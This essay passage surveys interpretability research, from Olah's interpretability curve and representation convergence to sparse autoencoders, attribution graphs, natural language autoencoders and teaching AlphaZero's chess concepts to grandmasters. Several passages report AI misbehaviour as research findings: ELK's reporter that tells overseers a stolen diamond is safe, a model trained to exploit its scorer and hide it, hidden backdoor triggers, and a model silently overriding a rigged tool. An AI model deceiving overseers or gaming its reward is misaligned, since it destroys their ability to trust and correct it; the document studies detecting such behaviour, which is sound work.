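In the comments under Hubinger's post, Olah confirmed that the summary was accurate. A reader asked where the curve would place AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go far better than any person. Olah, who called his answer wild speculation, thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped that people could grasp them with work. He expected the falling part of the curve to consist of ideas that are very useful but take "more and more effort to understand". On this account, understanding gets steadily harder but never becomes impossible. Hubinger added that the curve might fall because it assumes an unaided human reader, and that it might not fall at all for a person with enough help from AI.

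Olah's evidence for the rise in interpretability was that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, seemed easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, found this unconvincing. He wrote that researchers had not worked out how the networks built their apparently human concepts, and that a wide enough search for the images that most activate a unit can turn up unrecognizable ones. He also noted that neuroscientists struggle to recover people's concepts from their brains, even though people understand those concepts easily.

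Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether the rise continued after InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet. They compared it with eight other networks, the largest of which had about thirteen times as many weights. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. For each of 767 units, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

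When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the later networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to interpret either.

These results count against a steady rise, but they do not rule it out. Zimmermann and colleagues tested single units, and a network can represent a crisp concept as a direction that matches no single unit. The experiment also did not test the falling part of the curve, because the networks sorted pictures that people can also sort.

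### Agreement between models

Another reason to expect familiar concepts is that all models learn about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of real things, which correspond here to photographs and sentences.

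To measure agreement, they gave two models the same n inputs and found, for each input, the k others that each model placed nearest to it. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbours for input i, the score is the average overlap:

(1/n) × Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

If six of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that photograph contributes 0.6 to the score. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Huh and colleagues then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Their explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so demanding training leaves models less room to differ.

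Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity inflate the scores of large models. When each input produces thousands of activations and there are only about a thousand inputs, some measures show similarity even between unrelated sets of numbers. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

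Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired each picture with a random caption, so any similarity that remained was due to chance. A score counted only if it exceeded nearly all the scores from shuffled pairs, and when the score came from the best pair of layers, the shuffled scores did too. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. On measures that compare the whole arrangement at once, the trend largely disappeared. The correlation between agreement and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one such measure, and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. On the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed at about 0.85. Chance matters little there because, with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

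So models increasingly represent the same things as similar, but the distances they represent between things are not becoming more alike. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge with one another, and even with the human brain, as "already overwhelming". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but objects that a statistical model of reality is not the kind of thing a representation could converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the apparent convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations. The shuffling test supports that warning for measures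 of the whole arrangement, but much less for measures of nearest neighbours.

None of this shows that people can understand the concepts the models share. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction even though no human concept describes it. The tests also favour familiar concepts, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. A model that groups two pictures of beagles together is doing what a person would do, which is little evidence of which concepts it might use in protein chemistry, where it predicts things that people cannot. Convergence would still help people learn such concepts, because they would not have to start again with every new model.

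### Translating a model's picture of the world

People may not need to understand a model's concepts if they can get answers expressed in their own. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center examined how hard this might be and described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The report imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera there will show. Its owners train a second program, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can check its answers only in cases they understand themselves. One kind of reporter, the direct translator, finds the AI's own information about the diamond and puts it into words. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both get every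 training question right. Their answers differ when a thief steals the diamond and fools the camera in a way that no person would notice, because the human simulator still says the diamond is safe.

The translation would be easy if the AI divided the world into the same things as people do. If it doesn't, ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that a picture of the world contains. For example, the AI might think in terms of atoms where people think in terms of solid objects, or it might predict how societies behave from principles that never mention anyone's beliefs or wishes. ARC worried most about messy mismatches that fit neither pattern. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited others to work on the problem, says that ARC did not know how to do the direct translation.

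ARC argues that people may not be able to keep up with what an AI has learned, even if other AI systems help them do science faster. Its reason is that training a network and doing science are different processes, and either may reach a given piece of knowledge more efficiently. For example, a program that explained why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than a future AlphaFold that only predicted the fold. People could eventually understand what the predictor had learned, but by then the predictor might be out of date.

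ARC offers some hope that people could understand an AI's picture of the world. Because they already have the picture, they can watch it at work, which scientists cannot do with nature. Once they correctly matched its parts to ordinary things, it might "click into place" much faster than they could have built it themselves.

ARC searched for any plausible case in which a method would fail, so its report gives a reason for caution but does not estimate how often mismatches occur. The report also uses deliberately plain questions about diamonds and robbers. A solution would give people honest answers to questions they can already ask, without teaching them any of the model's concepts.

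### Whether any concept is closed to people

Philosophers disagreed about whether there are concepts that people could never learn long before the question was asked about AI models. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), defined a kind of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property. Monkeys can understand things that rats cannot, and he saw no reason why other minds could not understand things that people cannot. His main example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection and the brain through perception, and he argued that neither could ever lead them to the link between the two. He thought that the link was natural and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

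The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he called people universal explainers. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that the human brain is universal in the same way. People could then create any explanation that another mind could. They might be slower or run out of memory, but they can make up for both with computers and paper. On this view, the limits of rats and monkeys do not show that people have similar limits, because those animals do not create explanations at all.

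A person could run a program without understanding it. Deutsch can reply that understanding is a kind of computation, so a brain could run that too. Even if he is right, a person might not be able to learn to understand the program from her present concepts within a lifetime.

McGinn's argument also fits AI models badly because he thought people had no way to observe the link between brain and mind. In a network, people can record every activation and alter any of them. If people cannot grasp some concept in a model, the obstacle must be in how they form concepts, because they have all the data.

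In *The End of Science?* (2020), Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis draw a useful distinction between representing something accurately and grasping it intuitively. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, but mathematicians prove theorems about such spaces. They also argue that it is a mistake to ask what an unaided brain can do, because people think with notation, instruments, computers and one another, and can combine these aids without any obvious limit. So they ask anyone who declares something a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to solving it.

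Nobody could realistically meet that demand, so it is a good reply to claims that understanding is impossible, but it gives little reason for confidence. The choice of aids also matters, because a biologist who works out a new case with pencil and paper has extended her own understanding, while one who asks the model for the answer has only used the model. Hubinger's suggestion about help from AI has the same problem. A better sign of progress would be someone who could study a model's concept with every available aid and then predict new cases without running the model.

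## The view that a model can be taken apart into understandable pieces

Many interpretability researchers think people can already predict new cases in this way for small parts of some models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a network's working parts, then change one and see whether the output changes as they expected. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the modern programme to Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 described networks as meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms.

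Single units do not work well as understandable pieces, so supporters of this view use features, each spread across many units. They hold that a network's state at any moment is a sum of features, that most features stand for something a person could recognise, and that only a small fraction are active at once. A person might then need to understand only a few hundred features to follow how the network reached one answer, even if the network has millions.

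Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found some evidence that a small part of a network can reproduce much of what the whole network does. In a variety of language models, they searched for the part of a given size that best reproduced the whole network's output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next words. But it did not account for the unlikely words, and a small part of a model with billions of weights may still be too large to read.

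### Superposition

A layer with 10,000 activations would have room for only 10,000 features if it used one activation for each. Superposition lets it hold more by making each feature a direction, meaning a pattern across all 10,000 activations. The network adds together the patterns of whichever features are active.

Two features interfere to the extent that their directions are alike. The cosine of the angle between them measures this, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones, because two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. If two random directions of length 1 are rotated together so that one lies along an axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the other's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its 10,000 coordinates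 add up to 1, so each square is 1/10,000 on average. A typical coordinate is therefore about 0.01, which puts the angle within about half a degree of a right angle.

Much larger cosines are extremely rare. The chance that two random directions in n dimensions have a cosine above c or below −c is at most

2e^(−nc²/2)

For n = 10,000 and c = 0.1, this is about 4 in 10^22. Ten billion random directions form about 5 × 10^19 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break the limit is 0.02. So ten billion directions would very probably fit with every pair within six degrees of a right angle.

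This only works if few features are active at once. Suppose the network reads one feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up the results. The total is the feature's own strength plus a small contribution from every other active feature. If 100 others are active at strength 1, each contributes about 0.01 with a random sign, and together they distort the reading by about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. If 10,000 are active, the distortion is about 1, as large as the feature's own strength.

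The same thing happens with three features pointing 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When one is active at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as a typical unit does, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network still identifies the right two, but at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel and every reading is zero.

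Elhage and colleagues found that small networks store sparse features in overlapping directions, according to Pierucci and colleagues. But some concepts take other shapes. Pierucci and colleagues also cite a study that found models arranged weekdays and months in circles and used these circles for calendar arithmetic. A method that looks only for separate directions could find each day of the week but miss the circle they form.

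### Separating the features

Researchers who record a model's activations see only the sum, and have to work backwards to the features without knowing what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that does this. Let x be a list of activations. The autoencoder first calculates a strength for each of its features:

a = max(0, Wx + b)

Each row of W reads one feature, b sets a threshold for it, and negative results become zero. The list a is usually much longer than x, because there are more features than activations. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the feature directions, which are the columns of D and have length 1, in proportion to these strengths:

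x̂ = Da + c

Training adjusts all these numbers over a very large collection of activations to make the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The squared difference is the error in reconstructing x. The other term penalises active features, so training favours solutions that use few of them. Researchers choose λ. A higher value leaves fewer features active, which usually makes them easier to interpret but makes the reconstruction worse.

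The resulting features have no names, so researchers label a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

### From features to an answer

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point but not how that state leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another as the model produces an output.

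In a language model's layers, attention moves information between words, and blocks of ordinary units process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the ordinary units, called a cross-layer transcoder, which does roughly the same job with sparse features. For a given prompt, they held attention fixed, so that each feature's effect on a later one was the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a weight. For instance, if a "Texas" feature had strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2. The sum of all such contributions determines whether "say Austin" becomes active.

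Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using 30 million features. In one example, they asked the model to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might simply have associated Dallas with Austin.

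About a hundred features are active at each word fragment, but even a short prompt can have millions of connections between them. A program therefore removes the features and connections that matter least to the answer. In the standard setting, about a tenth of the features remain, and they explain about 20% less of the behaviour than the full set. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with related meanings.

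In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both routes lead to features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used the route through "Texas" and the shortcut at once.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups and then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".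 Someone who understood the graph could have predicted all these results, so people pass the whole test of understanding for this one answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they wrote that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The substitute also only approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ran one by itself in place of the ordinary units of an 18-layer test model, and it chose the same next word as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest words. Errors build up from layer to layer. If each of the 17 layers with ordinary units had a 4% chance of spoiling the answer, the two models would agree about 50% of the time (0.96^17). For each graph, the researchers therefore add correction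 terms called error nodes, which make the output match exactly but can't be interpreted.

The graphs also take attention as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word influenced the answer mainly through attention.

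### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one made from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activations. Since nobody knows what an activation encodes, Anthropic judges the explanation by the quality of the reconstruction.

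Both copies start by training on summaries that another model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Further training then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activations. The researchers score the pair by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A reconstruction scores 0 if it always guesses the average activations and 1 if it is perfect. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they lost 20% to 40% of the variance in converting activations to language and back.

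The two copies could have developed a private code that only looked like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the explanations describe. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line referred to a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines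 were odd. Replacing the model's activations with those rebuilt from the edited explanation did not change the rhyme.

In the rhyme experiment, the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers much more often. However, the behaviour was fragile and hard to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

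The explanations have also led people to things they could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The foreign language appeared in the explanations well before the model used it, which suggested that the model had guessed the user's native language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

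### The words a model is ready to use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started with a model's vocabulary. For each word or word fragment, they found the direction in the model's activations that tends to make the model produce it, immediately or later.

To do this, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer, hₗ, would change the activations at the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging over a thousand texts removed effects peculiar to any one of them:

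Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Multiplying hₗ by Jₗ, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are a readable list of what the model is ready to talk about. J-space is the set of states that are sums of a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared on the list in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

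The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the hidden step with swapping the answers directly. The hidden step mattered earlier in the network, so the model apparently identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations but has a large effect on what the model says. Researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part in J-space, which made up 6–7% of it, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

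Other abilities hardly depend on J-space. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Anthropic reports that J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts.

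The share of variance explained is a poor measure of how much people understand. An autoencoder that explains 70% of the variance could miss the small part that decides an answer, while a method that recovers less than 10% can find it. The important test is whether changing that part has the predicted effect.

The word list also covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, and it is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Most of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, but outsiders can try the method on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction.

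### Residue, labels and length

People who think a model has too many interacting parts would expect much of it to stay unexplained however good the tools become. So far, better tools have left less unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues found that their substitute matched the original model more often as they gave it more features. But each further gain may take much more training than the last, because the natural language autoencoders' scores rose roughly with the logarithm of training time. If ten times as much training added 0.1, going from 0.7 to 0.9 would take a hundred times as much.

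The residue may also contain the things people most want to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it. They argue that text explanations and sparse autoencoders complement each other, because text can capture information that is not stored along simple directions, while sparse autoencoders do not depend on what a model can put into words. Combining them helps only where one detects what the other misses, and someone reading the output of either could miss a representation that has no human meaning.

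A label can fit every example a researcher sees and still be wrong. The penalty on active features makes this likely. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing a red square with both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" feature halfway between them rebuilds the same activations at a strength of √2, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training may therefore create that feature and leave "red" inactive on red squares. A researcher who had seen the "red" feature become active on roses and postboxes would label it "red" and wrongly expect it to be active on red squares too. The problems Barez and colleagues list also include duplicate features, features that never become active, and autoencoders that find different features when their training starts from different random values.

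A person who spent one minute on each feature would need 57 years without a break to label 30 million of them. In automated interpretability, AI models write the labels or carry out other parts of the analysis. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, then predict each neuron's activity from the label alone. Only a little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Neurons are hard to label because of superposition, but the procedure shows how to test a label on text that GPT-4 did not see when writing it.

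Explanations in full sentences need even more checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text against the passage, but not claims about what the model was "thinking". They also warn that the verbalizer might draw its own inferences and describe something that is not in the activations.

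Independent methods can catch some of these mistakes. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The text explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing features for numbers ending in 91 before the tool returned a result. Much of the other checking also relied on AI models, with people comparing samples against their own judgement. These checks could miss errors that related models share.

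The explanations can also be too long to read. Even after a program removes the less important parts, an attribution graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 word fragments for each word fragment it explains. For a text of 10,000 fragments, it would write about five million, which would take a person around 250 hours to read and would describe only one layer of the model. Researchers group features, look for recurring themes or have another model summarize the explanations. These steps make the account easier to follow but may leave out what matters.

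### Narrower aims

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. Earlier in 2025, the team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples.

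In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge explanations by the decisions they make possible outside interpretability research. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether an AI diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and she cannot learn this from a map of influential pixels. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They still see a place for exploratory work. They also argue that practical tests help show whether a finding reflects the model or only the method.

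Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. The agent could find it without seeing the training data when it used a natural language autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, even though they found features for individual quirks such as adding chocolate to recipes.

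Success on a practical task doesn't require understanding. A probe can detect harmful requests without anyone knowing how the model recognises them, and an agent can find a hidden motive without tracing the computation behind it. But a probe covers only the problem it was designed for. A full account of the model might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, which is a good reason for some researchers to keep pursuing one. Barez and colleagues describe ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as separate orientations. Their survey also covers attempts to train networks that are easier to take apart, such as by keeping most of their weights at zero.

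### How much coverage would be enough

The Dallas and spider examples show that people can follow some of a model's answers. Showing that people can follow a model in general would require results on prompts the researchers had not chosen. Outsiders could pick prompts at random, and researchers could write an account of each answer that has no error nodes and can be read in about an hour. The view would hold for ordinary behaviour if readers with only the account could predict the effects of changing the prompt or particular features about nine times in ten, on nearly all the prompts.

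The researchers should also test the activity that their account omits, for example by replacing all of it with activity from unrelated prompts. If the model's answer stayed the same, the omitted activity would not matter for that answer, however much of the variance it contained. Otherwise, the account would be incomplete, even if its readers had predicted well.

Safety would require more than explaining a model's answers to most prompts. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in 10,000. Even if people could explain its answers to 99% of prompts, 100 of those 10,000 would remain unexplained, and the harmful one could easily be among them. Researchers would therefore need to do equally well on prompts chosen because they were unusual or likely to cause trouble. The 70% success rate on questions like the one about the spider is encouraging, but the researchers knew the hidden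 step in each question before they looked for it.

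## The view that people can learn what a model knows

People might learn a great deal from a model without fully understanding it. Been Kim, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should aim for this. She would look for something a model knows that people don't, and teach it to them.

Kim and her colleagues write M for what a machine knows and H for what people know. Most interpretability research looks for things in both, such as a language model's features for Texas. Kim wants to explore M − H, the part that only the machine has, and then enlarge H. She does not assume that people can learn everything in M − H. Her approach borrows from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that learners progress most on tasks they cannot yet do alone but can do with help.

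Teaching is easier when the teacher and the student already share some ideas. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could work out the values of many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero might have had no ideas in common with human players, since it learned chess only from the rules and from games against itself.

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

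In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The journal PNAS published a later version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search program that looks ahead along many lines of play. For any position, the researchers could compare the line AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered. They assumed the preferred line often contains more of some idea, such as active pieces, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that measured that idea.

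Let zₜ⁺ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ those after t moves of the worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that makes |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … as small as possible while satisfying

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

The dot stands for a weighted sum of the activations. If three activations are 3, 1 and 2 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 2 in the other, the weights 1, 0 and 0 give scores of 3 and 1, which satisfies the condition. Keeping the total size of the weights small pushes most of them to zero. Weights that are all zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum difference between the scores. Each additional move or rejected line adds a condition, which makes it less likely that a direction fits by luck. When a plan's purpose was to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

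The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, since those were more likely to be new to people. So they chose chess positions where two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one.

They also had to choose which layers to search, so they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' covered 7,857. The positions were about equally varied, so the difference seemed to come from something in the way AlphaZero plays.

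### Discarding most of them

This search produced many vectors, but some represented familiar ideas and others fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them by testing whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan satisfied the same condition and used them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. The other network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move on fewer than 20% of these puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

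A weak player may improve after studying any good games, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The second filter selected for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the k most important directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the k most important in human games. They kept a vector only if the human directions gave a larger error for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 or 18 in every thousand passed both filters.

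The novelty filter compares games, which are an imperfect record of what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it under time pressure, or because a simpler plan is enough to beat the opponent. Schut and colleagues note that people play to win against particular opponents, while AlphaZero learned to play the best move.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. In phase 1, each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. According to the preprint, they worked at home and had two hours for phase 1, one for phase 2 and two for phase 3.

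| Player | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The published version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but it also reports a gain of six percentage points, which fits only 7 of 16.

In one puzzle, taken from the ninth move of a game, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5, further along the same diagonal. Black then attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White seems to have wasted a move, because the bishop is now where the grandmaster put it and Black has gained an extra pawn move.

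The reason appears a few moves later. White's queen captures on d4, and Black moves a knight out of the way so that a bishop attacks the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. But the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed, so White has the better position. If that pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

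The players called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural". The concept is hard to define. In another puzzle for the same concept, White quietly moves the queen and prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by moving pieces to better squares, but they admit that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

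### How much the scores show

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average, so a gain seven times its standard error would be very strong evidence.

A standard error that small is inconsistent with their other figures. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, and these changes are whole numbers that add up to 11. The smallest standard error such changes could have is about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error. Chance alone would still seldom produce a gain like that across all the concepts, although player 4 improved by only one puzzle.

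A bigger problem is that the gain may have come from something other than the concepts. The researchers split the puzzles at random between the phases, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder. The players may also have learned in phase 2 that the right answer was usually a strange, quiet move. Schut and colleagues accept that this might explain part of the gain, though they argue that top players look for such moves anyway. The first player's results make this explanation hard to dismiss, because anyone who gets 0 of 12 has good reason to distrust their first idea next time.

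A control group could separate these explanations. Some players would study AlphaZero's lines for random positions, as some of the student networks did, and then try the same test puzzles. If half of the gain from 25% to 46% came from the concepts, the control group would reach about 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the experiment would need about 375 puzzle attempts per group, or 31 players attempting 12 puzzles each. It would have to include players who have never been world champion, but there are well over a thousand grandmasters to recruit from.

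Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. Orgad and colleagues list it among the few that propose a concrete use for interpretability and show that it works, which is generous for a study with four players and no control group.

### Whether finding the move shows understanding

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero plays far better than any person, but another move may sometimes be just as good. A player could also find the right move for the wrong reason. According to the preprint, the researchers used the players' written comments to identify such answers and marked them as incorrect, so the scores measure more than lucky guesses. Other people can't check this marking, because the researchers kept the individual answers private.

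The players may also have missed moves in phase 1 because they didn't calculate far enough, an objection a chess blogger makes in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. To see why the bishop belongs on g5, a player has to look about six moves ahead to a position where White has lost the queen, and then judge that position correctly. Someone who knew the idea could fail to see that far, and someone who saw further after phase 2 might just have been trying harder.

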